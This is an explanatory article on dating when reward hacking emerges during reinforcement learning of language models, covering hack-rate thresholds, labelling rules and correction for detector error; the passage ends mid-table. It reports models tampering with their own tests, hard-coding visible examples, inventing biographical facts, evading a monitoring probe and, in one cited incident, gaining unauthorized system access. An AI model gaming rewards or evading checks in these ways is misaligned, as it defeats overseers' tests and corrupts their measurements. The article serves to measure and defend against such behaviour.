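# Defining the moment an exploit has emerged in a reinforcement learning run

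## What it means to date reward hacking within a run

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and adjusting the model so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Companies that build large language models use it late in training, especially on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model may produce answers that tamper with their own tests so that the tests pass whether or not the code works.

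When reward hacking turns up in training, the people responsible usually want to know when it began. There is usually no single moment, because the share of answers that cheat climbs from nearly zero to a large part of the total over dozens or hundreds of updates. To give a date, someone has to decide what "began" means and which rule will detect it. Two careful people can look at the same record and give dates forty updates apart.

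### One run, step by step

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, for a total of 256 answers, or rollouts. A grading program gave 3 points to an answer that passed the problem's tests and half a point to one that only compiled, and the training algorithm used these rewards to update the model once. A run consists of 400 such steps from the starting model. They ran every experiment ten times with different seeds, which determine a run's random choices and here mainly changed the order of the problems. Hacking emerged earlier in some runs than in others.

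The flaw is that an answer's code can replace the function that runs the tests, and the grader then relies on the replacement. The problem text mentions the function's name but never suggests replacing it. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier write-up of this test-overwriting environment, counts a rollout as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the true ones. The researchers had the true tests, so a program could label every rollout, which isn't possible in many real training environments. The hack rate at a step is the share of that step's rollouts that are hacks. With 256 rollouts per step, each hack adds about 0.4 percentage points to the rate.

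Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps with the flaw in place, it hacked in about 79% of its answers.

Wong and colleagues computed each update with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that compares answers to the same problem. Suppose that fifteen of the sixteen answers to a problem compile but fail, and one tampers with the tests. Under their rewards, each failure gets 0.5 and the hack gets 3.5, so the average is about 0.69. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation within the group. The resulting score, called the answer's advantage, is about +3.9 for the hack and −0.26 for each failure. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to their advantage. Because the model uses the same parameters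 for all problems, similar tampering on other problems becomes more likely too.

An honest correct answer also earns 3.5, so if all sixteen answers hack, or if eight hack and eight solve the problem, every reward in the group is equal and the group has no effect on the model. Hacking increases only where the model would otherwise fail, which fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems in the training set can reduce it.

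### Why the shortcut spreads

The general rule behind this growth comes from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, also describes a training update. For each possible answer, let ω be its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in a trait's average level then equals the covariance between ω and the trait, provided that an answer keeps its label from one update to the next, as a hack does. For a yes-or-no trait with rate p, the covariance works out to

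Δp = p(1 − p)(ω_H − ω_N)

where ω_H is the average of ω among hacks and ω_N the average among all other answers. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered arithmetic questions accompanied by a hint, which was sometimes wrong. They rewarded only correct answers. The change they computed from the covariance closely matched the measured growth in the model's habit of following wrong hints.

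If p is zero, the right-hand side is zero: an exploit that the model never produces cannot spread. For any other p, the equation implies that each update multiplies the odds of hacking, p/(1 − p), by ω_H/ω_N. Suppose that this factor stays the same throughout the run. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, then rises by a fixed amount s at every step, and the hack rate follows a logistic curve:

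p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(t − m)))

Here t is the training step and m the step at which half of all rollouts are hacks. Solving for the step at which the curve reaches a threshold τ gives

t = m + ln(τ/(1 − τ))/s

With m = 100 and s = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, the crossings fall as follows.

| Threshold τ | Log-odds | Step of crossing | Expected hacks in 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
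| 2% | −3.89 | 61 | 5 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 78 | 26 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 128 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 122 | 230 |

Changing m shifts all four dates by the same amount. Reducing s spreads them out. At s = 0.05, the 2% crossing comes 78 steps before the midpoint, compared with 39 in the table.

The log-odds scale has solid support. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each training problem, and updates them as logits, the many-category version of log-odds. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that the simulator had not seen, where a recipe is the starting model, task order and settings that several runs share. The simulator's predicted median date was off by 11.3% on average, compared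 with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe.

The constant slope has much less behind it. In the simulator of Deng and colleagues, each update depends on which answers happened to turn up in the batch. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers at the company Reflection proposed a growth equation in which the slope changes with the rate itself:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

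L is the log-odds of a behavior, π its share of rollouts, g its reward lead over the alternatives in within-group standard deviations, and κη a learning constant that the developers fitted on one finished run. Under this equation, a behavior at 1% gains log-odds about ten times as fast as one at 0.1%. If a logistic curve and a curve from Reflection's equation with g held fixed both start at 0.09% and reach 50% at step 100, the logistic curve passes 2% near step 44 and the other only around step 95. A hack's real reward lead is probably larger while hacks are rare, as in the worked group of sixteen above, which would make the second date earlier. Reflection's evidence is more about the direction of change than the shape of the curve, since its developers used measurements taken before training to predict whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Apollo Research's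 *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) continues work on the causes of the slope by introducing a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common.

### Four events that share the name "onset"

The earliest candidate for the date of emergence is the step at which a hack first appears in any rollout. In the test-overwriting environment, at a rate of 0.09%, a hack or an attempt turns up about once every four steps, and a run has a 90% chance of producing one within its first ten. *Steering RL Training* says that the model discovers the loophole in roughly 80 to 100 steps, but "discovers" there has to mean the takeoff, because the first samples came long before. The date of the first hack is useful to whoever maintains the environment, because a single example proves that the model can find the flaw. But the first hack is a poor alarm, because it would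 set the alarm off in nearly every run, including runs in which the hacks never multiply. Its date also depends heavily on batch size, since a rare answer turns up sooner in a larger batch.

Someone raising an alarm needs to know when the rate of reward hacking begins sustained growth. They want to know while the rate is still low, but every false alarm interrupts a run, so they have to trade speed against certainty. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) leaned toward certainty and fixed its rule before training. The ten-step average of the rate had to reach at least 20% and then stay at 10% or more for twenty further steps. This rule dates the growth well in hindsight, but nobody can apply it during a run until the twenty steps have passed.

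The start of growth also matters to someone choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, to roll back to. A low hack rate is a misleading guide. On the illustrative curve, the copy from step 61 hacks in only 2% of its answers, but its odds of hacking are about 450 times what they were at step 0. If training resumes from that copy with the flaw still in place, hacking reaches 50% after another 39 steps, where the original model needed 100. A safe checkpoint has to come from before the growth starts, and even then rolling back only delays the hacking unless somebody fixes the flaw in the environment. After the incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its work to fix and remove environments that reward misaligned behavior, and that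 reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

A third event is the step at which hacking becomes the most common behavior. In *Steering RL Training* and in the later paper, the researchers tested whether hacks outnumbered correct answers, while Deng and colleagues required at least half of all rollouts to be hacks. Because many answers are neither hacks nor correct, the two tests can pick different steps. Wong and colleagues put the model's solve rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out, so hacks can outnumber correct answers well before they make up half of all rollouts. The illustrative curve reaches 35% at step 94.

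A date in this middle stretch is useful for comparing recipes because a small error in the measured rate shifts it far less than it shifts a date set at 2%. The illustrative curve rises by 2.5 percentage points a step at its midpoint but only 0.2 points a step at 2%. Someone counting hacked runs only needs to know whether each run was hacked by the last step observed. That count still depends on the length of the run, since a run whose takeoff comes at step 250 is clean in a 200-step experiment and hacked in a 400-step one.

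Harm to the real task is the last of the four, and dating it requires measuring not only the hack rate but also how often the model solves problems honestly, preferably with the flaw closed. The harm can come well after hacking starts. In some runs of the test-overwriting environment, the model first learned to tamper with the tests even when its code was correct, and plain hacks replaced these answers only towards the end. The harm can also begin as hacking emerges. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic game whose true score could be computed exactly. As hacking emerged, some models that had stopped improving at the game turned to the exploit, and others abandoned solutions they had been getting right.

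A model may also improve less than it otherwise would have, without getting worse. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, the model trained without repairs honestly solved 9.5% of held-out tasks at step 160, against 19.0% for a model whose environments the researchers repaired during training. A log of the first run would show no decline, so the loss is visible only by comparison with the second run. Anyone deciding which checkpoint to keep for use needs to measure this loss as well as the hack rate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments designed to locate the onset step and observe the loss of capability together.

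### Where real runs leave the curve

The logistic curve always ends at 100%, but real hack rates often level off lower. Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models some examples of hacking before reinforcement learning. One model's hack rate reached about 80%. In the other two, the rates settled at about 19% and 40% when hacks made up 5% of the examples, and at 45 to 52% when hacks made up a larger share. Under a rule that requires half of all rollouts to hack, a run that hacks steadily 40% of the time would be recorded as never having started.

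The test-overwriting environment shows one way a ceiling on the hack rate can form. After training, about 93% of answers tampered with the tests, but in 14% of answers the code was also correct, so they did not count as hacks. Tampering earns full reward whether or not the code is correct, so GRPO does not favor hacks over these answers.

A ceiling c changes the formula. If the rate follows c/(1 + exp(−s(t − m))), the crossing moves to

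t = m + ln(τ/(c − τ))/s

and exists only for τ below c. With the earlier values of m and s and a ceiling of 52%, the 10% crossing shifts from step 78 to step 86. The 50% crossing shifts from 100 to 132, because the curve creeps up to its limit. Thresholds close to the ceiling are the most fragile.

The illustrative curve begins at 0.0045%, a twentieth of the rate measured in the untrained model. If a model already hacks in 5% of its answers, it has passed a 2% threshold before the first update, so "onset" at that threshold is meaningless. The formula also implies that, for a fixed slope, a higher starting rate always brings an earlier date: each tenfold increase in the starting odds moves the date 23 steps earlier at s = 0.1. In Deng and colleagues' runs, however, a model with a higher rate before training could take substantially longer to become dominated by hacking. The slope must therefore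 differ between recipes by enough to outweigh the effect of the higher starting rate.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff on logic tasks. In some of its runs, honesty dropped during training and then recovered as the model got better at the tasks. Hacking could likewise rise and then fall, because in GRPO a hack has an advantage only over answers that fail, and that advantage disappears as the model learns to succeed. In such a run, the hacking rate crosses a threshold on the way up and again on the way down. The first crossing correctly dates the start of hacking that did not last, but a rule that also requires persistence may give no date.

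## Deciding what counts as a hack and correcting for detector error

Computing a hack rate requires deciding which answers count as hacks and which belong in the total. Either decision can move the onset by ten steps or more, apart from any effect of the threshold.

### Labelling one answer

Deng and colleagues trained models on one pool of LeetCode problems with two different flaws, and wrote a separate labelling rule for each. In the test-overwriting environment, they label an answer a hack if its own test function approves code that fails the true tests. They also label it a hack if the function is rigged, even if the trick fails or the code is correct, because the rigging shows an intent to cheat. They define a function as rigged if it approves a placeholder that only returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the true tests.

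Their other environment, which they call lazy, prints a few example tests in the prompt, asks for minimal code, and gives full reward to any answer that passes the examples. An answer counts as a hack only if it passes every visible example and fails every hidden test. A partly correct algorithm that happens to fit the examples goes into a category called "other". The strict rule makes sense given what they saw in training. Among answers that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually became dominant. Under a looser rule, the measured hack rate would have started high, mostly because of honest bugs. The strict rule also misses some hacks. On a yes-or-no problem, an answer that memorizes the examples and returns "no" for everything else will pass some hidden tests by luck, so it isn't labeled a hack.

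*Steering RL Training* counts only successful hacks. The two rules for the test-overwriting environment agree on the plain cases and part ways in between.

| Answer | *Steering RL Training* | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code, own test function approves it | hack | hack |
| Wrong code, rigged test function that still fails it | attempted hack | hack |
| Correct code, rigged test function | correct but attempted | hack |
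| Correct code, fair test function | correct but attempted | correct |
| Correct code, no test function | correct | correct |

After the training runs in *Steering RL Training*, the model hacked in 79% of its answers if only successful hacks count, and in up to about 93% if attempts count too. How much this choice changes the date of emergence depends on how often tampering comes with correct code. Suppose tampering of every kind follows the illustrative curve and reaches 50% at step 100. If 15% of the tampering answers contain correct code, about the share at the end of those runs, successful hacks alone reach 50% four steps later. If 35% do, roughly the rate at which the model solved problems when hacking emerged, they reach it 12 steps later.

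Counting attempts as well as successes can also reveal growth that a count of successes alone would miss. In one experiment in *Steering RL Training*, the researchers removed every successful hack from the training updates. Successful hacking rose only to 0.9%, while attempts persisted and grew. Attempts are probably the better count for an early warning, but successes are better for measuring damage to the real task, because a correct answer with a rigged test function is still correct.

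Some hacks are a matter of degree, so detecting them requires a cutoff. In the biography environment of Wong and colleagues, a model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns too much reward for detail, so it learns to invent facts. They call a biography a hack if its correctness score is below 0.20 and its detail score is above 0.70. They set these cutoffs from the scores of their baseline models. The untrained model already averaged 0.23 on correctness but only 0.30 on detail, so the detail score is the main difference between a hack and an ordinary bad biography, and moving the detail cutoff would move the onset in every run.

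### Choosing the denominator

The hack rate is usually computed over every rollout at a step, which can cap it for reasons unrelated to the model. In the medical environment of Wong and colleagues, the patient's message ends with a leading question, and half of these questions suggest a wrong diagnosis. A hack is an answer that agrees with a wrong suggestion. A model that agreed with every patient would have a hack rate of 50% over all rollouts and 100% over the rollouts where a hack was possible. With a 50% threshold, whether the first rate crossed it would depend on chance, while the second would cross it easily.

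Other researchers look for the shortcut only among high-scoring answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, an environment in which the language model that grades answers has a known, planted bias, such as a bonus for self-praise. The researchers measured the share of answers scoring at least 0.99 that used the shortcut, and left it undefined at any step with fewer than 20 such answers. This share was one of two signals in their sweep over twelve pairs of thresholds.

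The narrower denominator shifts the date by an amount that is easy to work out. Let a be the share of hacks that score high and b the share of all other answers that do. Then

odds among high-scoring answers = odds among all answers × a/b

On the log-odds scale, this adds the constant ln(a/b), so every crossing on the illustrative curve happens ln(a/b)/s steps earlier. If all hacks and 35% of other answers score high, the shift is 10 or 11 steps at s = 0.1. The ratio a/b is probably larger in CHERRL, where the planted bias adds 0.5 to the score. An answer with the shortcut needs a quality score of only 0.49 to get into the high-scoring group, while an answer without it needs 0.99. The high-scoring share describes what the training algorithm is reinforcing, and the overall share describes what the model does. Both are reasonable to track, but an onset measured with one isn't comparable to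 an onset measured with the other.

### What an imperfect detector does to the curve

Where no true tests exist, the label usually comes from a language model that reads the answer, or from a small classifier. Such a detector can miss real hacks and flag honest answers. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real hacks that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of honest answers that it does not flag, so its false-positive rate is 1 − Sp.

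If the true hack rate is p, the flagged answers consist of the hacks that the detector catches and the honest answers that it flags by mistake. The observed rate q is therefore

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p

So the observed curve is the true curve rescaled to lie between a floor of 1 − Sp and a ceiling of Se. The table shows how this affects the crossings on the illustrative curve, whose midpoint is at step 100, for several hypothetical detectors.

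| Detector | Step at which the observed rate reaches 2% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 61 | 78 | 100 |
| Se 60%, Sp 100% | 66 | 84 | 116 |
| Se 30%, Sp 100% | 74 | 93 | never |
| Se 90%, Sp 99% | 55 | 78 | 102 |
| Se 90%, Sp 95% | from the start | 72 | 101 |

False positives matter most when the threshold is low. At a 5% false-positive rate, a detector flags about 13 answers in a batch of 256 honest ones, and 6 flags are enough to cross a 2% threshold. A run with no hacking would therefore exceed the threshold in about 99 of every 100 steps, starting from the first. The false flags also raise the flat part of any broken line fitted to the series.

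Missed hacks delay the measured onset most when the threshold is high. With a sensitivity of 60%, the observed rate reaches 50% only when the true rate is 50/60, or 83%, which on the illustrative curve happens about 16 steps after the true rate crosses 50%. The same detector delays a 2% crossing by only five steps. With a sensitivity of 30%, the observed rate can never exceed 30%, so even a run in which every answer is a hack never reaches a 50% threshold, and a count of hacked runs would leave it out.

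### Turning the observed rate back into a true one

Solving the same equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its derivation and weak points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity judging 1,000 answers, along with 200 further answers with known labels. The 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

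The correction matters most when the rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. Correction changed raw rates of 5 to 8% the most, and changed raw rates of around 20% by less than one percentage point. With those error rates, the formula lowers a raw 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw 20% at 20%, because at that point the missed cases and the false alarms cancel.

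Correcting the threshold once is often an easier way to date an onset than correcting the rate at every step. For a detector with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, a true rate of τ corresponds to an observed rate of Se·τ + (1 − Sp)(1 − τ). With Se at 90% and Sp at 95%, a 2% threshold on the true rate becomes a 6.7% threshold on the observed rate.

That gives the right threshold on average, but the estimate is much less certain than the raw count suggests. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

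[q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers the detector judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real hacks and honest answers that people labelled to estimate Se and Sp. Suppose a batch has 256 answers, p is 2%, and Se and Sp are 90% and 95%, each estimated from 100 labelled answers. The standard error on the estimated 2% rate is then 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a perfect detector. At a true rate of 50%, the relative increase is much smaller, from 3.1 points with a perfect detector to 4.3 with this one.

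About 70% of the extra variance at 2% comes from the m₀ term, which reflects uncertainty about specificity. Running the detector on more answers does not reduce that uncertainty, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about model graders in general. Even with unlimited judged answers, the standard error in the example would still be 2.5 points.

The same labelled sample corrects every step of the run, so a small error in the estimated specificity shifts the whole low part of the curve up or down by about the same amount. This makes the rise from the starting level easier to measure than the level itself. The first steps of the run can also be used to estimate the false-positive rate. If the starting model almost never hacks, nearly every flag in the first 20 steps is false, and 20 steps of 256 answers are enough to estimate a 5% false-positive rate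 to within about 0.3 percentage points. Wong and colleagues mention false-positive rates in the first 15 to 20 steps as another way they could have tuned their detector. This method fails if the starting model already hacks or if the false-positive rate changes later.

The share of flagged answers that are real hacks depends on the true hack rate, so multiplying every observed rate in a run by a share measured from hand-checked flags gives wrong estimates. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 95% of flags are real when half of all answers are hacks, but only 27% are real when 2% are. Lee and colleagues compared several corrections in a setting where the true rate differed between the labelled sample and the answers under study, and only the Rogan–Gladen formula stayed unbiased. The true rate also changes in any run where a hack emerges, which is a strong reason to prefer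 that formula. This result holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### When sensitivity falls during the run

That assumption can fail during training. Suppose that a detector never flags an honest answer, and that its sensitivity falls from 68% to 30% while the true hack rate doubles from 30% to 60%. The observed rate goes from 20% to 18%, so someone reading the log would conclude that hacking had leveled off or declined. Correcting the 18% with the old sensitivity gives 26%, which is still a decline from 30%, so the correction only makes the mistake look more rigorous. Rising sensitivity can cause the opposite error. If the true rate stays at 20% while sensitivity rises from 30% to 68%, the observed rate climbs from 6% to 14% and crosses a 10% threshold although the model's behavior has not changed.

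In the biography environment, Wong and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They had trained it on an existing dataset of hallucinations. The probe flagged 68% of the hacks in labelled biographies, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.

On the labelled biographies, the probe also flagged 32% of the honest ones. If that false-positive rate held during training, the observed rate would be about 32% with no hacks among the answers and 30% with all hacks, so a run could go from entirely clean to entirely hacked with almost no change in the observed rate. No formula can correct such a series, because Se + Sp − 1 would be about −0.02 and, as Edwards and colleagues explain, a test that is equally likely to flag cases and non-cases provides no information about how common the cases are.

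For calibration, two checkpoints of one run are two different models, and using one calibration for two models can make a comparison between them less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, with a larger language model as the grader. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. The Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration made the error larger, putting Gemma 33 points lower with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points lower, which excluded the true difference.

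The problem was that the grader judged Qwen's answers much better than Gemma's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, which is Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the correction. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points lower to 53 points higher, too wide to show even the direction of the difference.

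Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the hand-labelled rate and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the detector's rate on all answers and its rate on the labelled ones. The multiple shrinks toward zero when the detector is poor, so the estimate falls back on the hand labels instead of becoming extreme. On the biology questions, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but estimated it at 14.9 points, which is still too large. According to Fiedler, the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) showed that PPI++ has the greatest advantage over Rogan–Gladen when the grader is weak. PPI++ needs fresh hand labels for every model, or for every phase of a run.

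### Measuring sensitivity and specificity by hand

Detectors can drift, so the labels used to calibrate a detector should come from several phases of the run being studied. The audit in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is a good model for the sampling. The researchers took ten answers from before the onset, ten from around it and ten from after it in each of four runs, then shuffled all 120. Five of the researchers independently labelled the shortcut in every answer as absent, weak or dominant, without seeing the training step, the reward or any detector's output.

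All five agreed on 85 of the 120 answers. In 16 of the other 35, they disagreed only over "absent" versus "weak". These 16 matter most for an onset date, because the cutoff for a yes-or-no label has to fall somewhere near there. The audit tested whether people could agree, and ten answers per phase would be far too few to measure sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 70%, an estimate from ten hacks would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

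People also need to label answers that the detector did not flag, to find the hacks it missed. Suppose a stretch of 20 steps contains 5,000 answers and the detector flagged 500 of them. A reader checks 100 flagged answers and finds 80 hacks, then checks 100 unflagged answers and finds 4. Scaling up gives 400 hacks among the flagged answers and 180 among the other 4,500. The detector's estimated sensitivity is 400/580, or 69%, and its estimated specificity is 4,320/4,420, or 98%. The estimated true hack rate in that stretch is 580/5,000, or 11.6%, compared with an observed rate of 10%.

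These numbers depend heavily on the 4 hacks among the unflagged answers. The 95% interval for 4 out of 100 is about 1% to 10%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% to 89%. Narrowing that range requires reading more unflagged answers, though this is tedious and most of them will be honest.

Lee and colleagues worked out that, for a fixed labelling budget, the ratio of honest answers to hacks in the labelled set should be about (1/q − 1)√κ, where q is the observed hack rate and κ is the false-positive rate divided by the share of hacks that the detector misses. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, the best mix is about ten honest answers for every hack when the observed rate is 6.7%, and slightly more hacks than honest answers when the true rate is around 50%. They suggest first estimating κ from a pilot of about ten answers of each type. Their rule assumes a fairly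 accurate detector, so it offers little guidance for one like the biography probe.

Overall accuracy can't replace the two separate numbers, because a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate when 2% of answers are hacks.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval, and the same makes sense for comparing the phases of a run. If the interval clearly excludes zero, a single correction is not enough for the whole curve. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that a single correction is enough, because small samples produce wide intervals. In Fiedler's mathematics questions, the difference was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still produced a confident estimate of a gap between two models with almost identical accuracy.

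*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) provides a model that could be a compromise between calibrating the detector once for the whole run and calibrating it separately for every phase. The model lets sensitivity and specificity vary between experiments around a common average, so the estimates for each experiment also draw on data from the others. Training phases could take the place of experiments, but the model would need a few phases with decent samples to estimate well how much sensitivity and specificity vary.

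Human labels also contain errors, as do the automatic labels that researchers treat as truth. In a blind check of the biography environment, people agreed 88.5% of the time with the language model that verified individual facts. In the medical environment, agreement with the grader was 96%, but on only 50 answers. Sensitivity measured against such labels is the share of labeled hacks that a detector catches, which may differ from the share of real hacks it catches.

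### Rates near zero

The correction is least reliable at the start of growth, when hacks are still rare. Medical researchers have run into the same difficulty with rare diseases. In a worked example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's specificity was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been close to zero or higher than the raw 5.3%.

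A large sample does not remove uncertainty about a test's error rates. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) examines a Spanish survey of coronavirus antibodies with 61,075 participants, assuming that 5% tested positive. The test had an estimated sensitivity of 82.1% and an estimated specificity of 100%, but the interval for specificity went down to 96.5%. The corrected infection rate is 6.1% if specificity is 100% and 1.9% if it is 96.5%. The interval for the infection rate was very narrow when the error rates were treated as known and much wider when they were not.

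*Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) describes a similar change for a survey in California in which 1.5% of people tested positive. The interval for the infection rate widened from 0.7%–1.8% to 0.3%–2.4%, mostly because the new analysis allowed the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. If a detector's error rates vary between phases of a training run, a 2% threshold would require more precision than that survey achieved.

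The formula also produces impossible values near zero. With 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity, a batch with 9 flags out of 256 has a corrected rate of −1.7%. Rounding a single value up to zero is harmless, but rounding every negative value up before averaging over steps removes only the negative errors, so a clean run appears to have a hack rate above zero. It is better to average first and round at the end. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version, which adds one success and one failure to each count of hand labels.

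When hacks are very rare, it can be better to skip the detector. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of hand labels: correcting a detector that has unlimited answers to judge, and estimating the rate directly from a random sample. A detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity gives the better estimate only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. At 99%, the lower limit falls to about 1%. This comparison covers a single estimate, so it somewhat understates the detector's value across a run, where one set of labels can correct estimates at many steps if the error rates stay constant. Even so, hand-labelling a few hundred answers from the steps where growth seems to begin may date the exploit's emergence better than any correction.

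Hand-labelling is the only option when the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the conversations of automated agents handling transactions. The model caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found, and in one set it reported a defect rate of 0% where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. When q is zero, the numerator of the correction is Sp − 1, which is zero or negative, so the formula returns no defects whatever the sensitivity is. But a person who reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers and finds no hack can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged answers are hacks.

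## Choosing a threshold on the hack rate

Even with a well-corrected hack rate, researchers need to choose a threshold to date the start of hacking. They have chosen thresholds from 2% to 50%. Most had a sensible reason tied to their own question, but the resulting dates can differ by tens or hundreds of training steps.

### Rules in use

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, treated hacking as learned once more than 2% of the episodes (attempts at a task) in a training step were successful hacks. They were studying whether a model that learns to hack coding tasks also starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, so they needed a point early in the rise of the hack rate to compare with the timing of changes in other behavior. The threshold is meant to mark the start of sustained growth, although a single step above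 2% is enough to meet it.

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, set their threshold at half of all rollouts, which marks when hacking becomes dominant. They wanted to compare recipes before doing full runs, so they needed to know how long a recipe can train before hacking takes over. If a run never reaches 50%, they use its last step as the date.

Wong and colleagues ask whether hacks outnumber correct answers, which also dates dominance, but with a bar that moves with the model's skill. Suppose that a share a of the answers that are not hacks is correct. Hacks then outnumber correct answers when p > a(1 − p), or

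p/(1 − p) > a

The exploit has emerged when the odds of hacking reach a, the solve rate among answers that don't hack. On a logistic curve with midpoint m and slope s, this happens at step t = m + ln(a)/s. If a is 35%, the threshold is a hack rate of 26%, which the illustrative curve (midpoint at step 100, slope 0.1) reaches around step 90.

A threshold that moves with the solve rate complicates comparisons between datasets. On an easier set of problems, where the untrained model solved 49% instead of 20%, Wong and colleagues found that hacking came about 70 steps later on average. Part of that delay comes from the rule itself, because the threshold rises from a hack rate of 17% to 33%. This adds ln(0.49/0.20)/s steps, or about 11 if the slope s is 0.08, roughly what it takes to climb from 0.09% to 50% in 90 steps. Most of the 70 steps therefore seems to be a real effect of the easier problems,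 though solve rates change during training and the calculation is rough.

They also count a model as hacking if it gets fewer than about 6% of its answers right, half the untrained model's rate. This condition detects harm to the real task that a threshold on the hack rate alone would miss. For example, some models that Wong and colleagues trained against a probe produced only wrong answers while shifting their internal representations away from what the probe detects.

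Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They dated "sustained" hacking from the first checkpoint at which the hack rate was at least 25% for two evaluations in a row, about step 164. By the time a run meets this rule, the growth in hacking is already well under way.

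The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) support a 50% threshold for a reason based on the training algorithm. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model on writing tasks with a hidden reward for using a particular word, such as "silver". It defines "liftoff" as the point at which the word appears in half of all answers and stays there. For a yes-or-no reward, the variance within a batch is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the hack rate, and this is largest at 50%. In every run in which the model hacked, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of liftoff. The Price equation for a training update also contains p(1 − p), so if the slope is constant, the hack rate grows fastest, in percentage points per step, at 50%. On the log-odds scale, however, 50% is not special.

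### What a change of threshold does to the date

Under the logistic curve, the time between two thresholds is the difference between their log-odds divided by s. Going from 2% to 50% takes 3.9/s steps, which is 39 steps on the illustrative curve and 195 steps at s = 0.02.

| Rule | Event it dates | Steps before the midpoint, s = 0.1 | Steps before the midpoint, s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2% of rollouts are hacks | start of growth | 39 | 195 |
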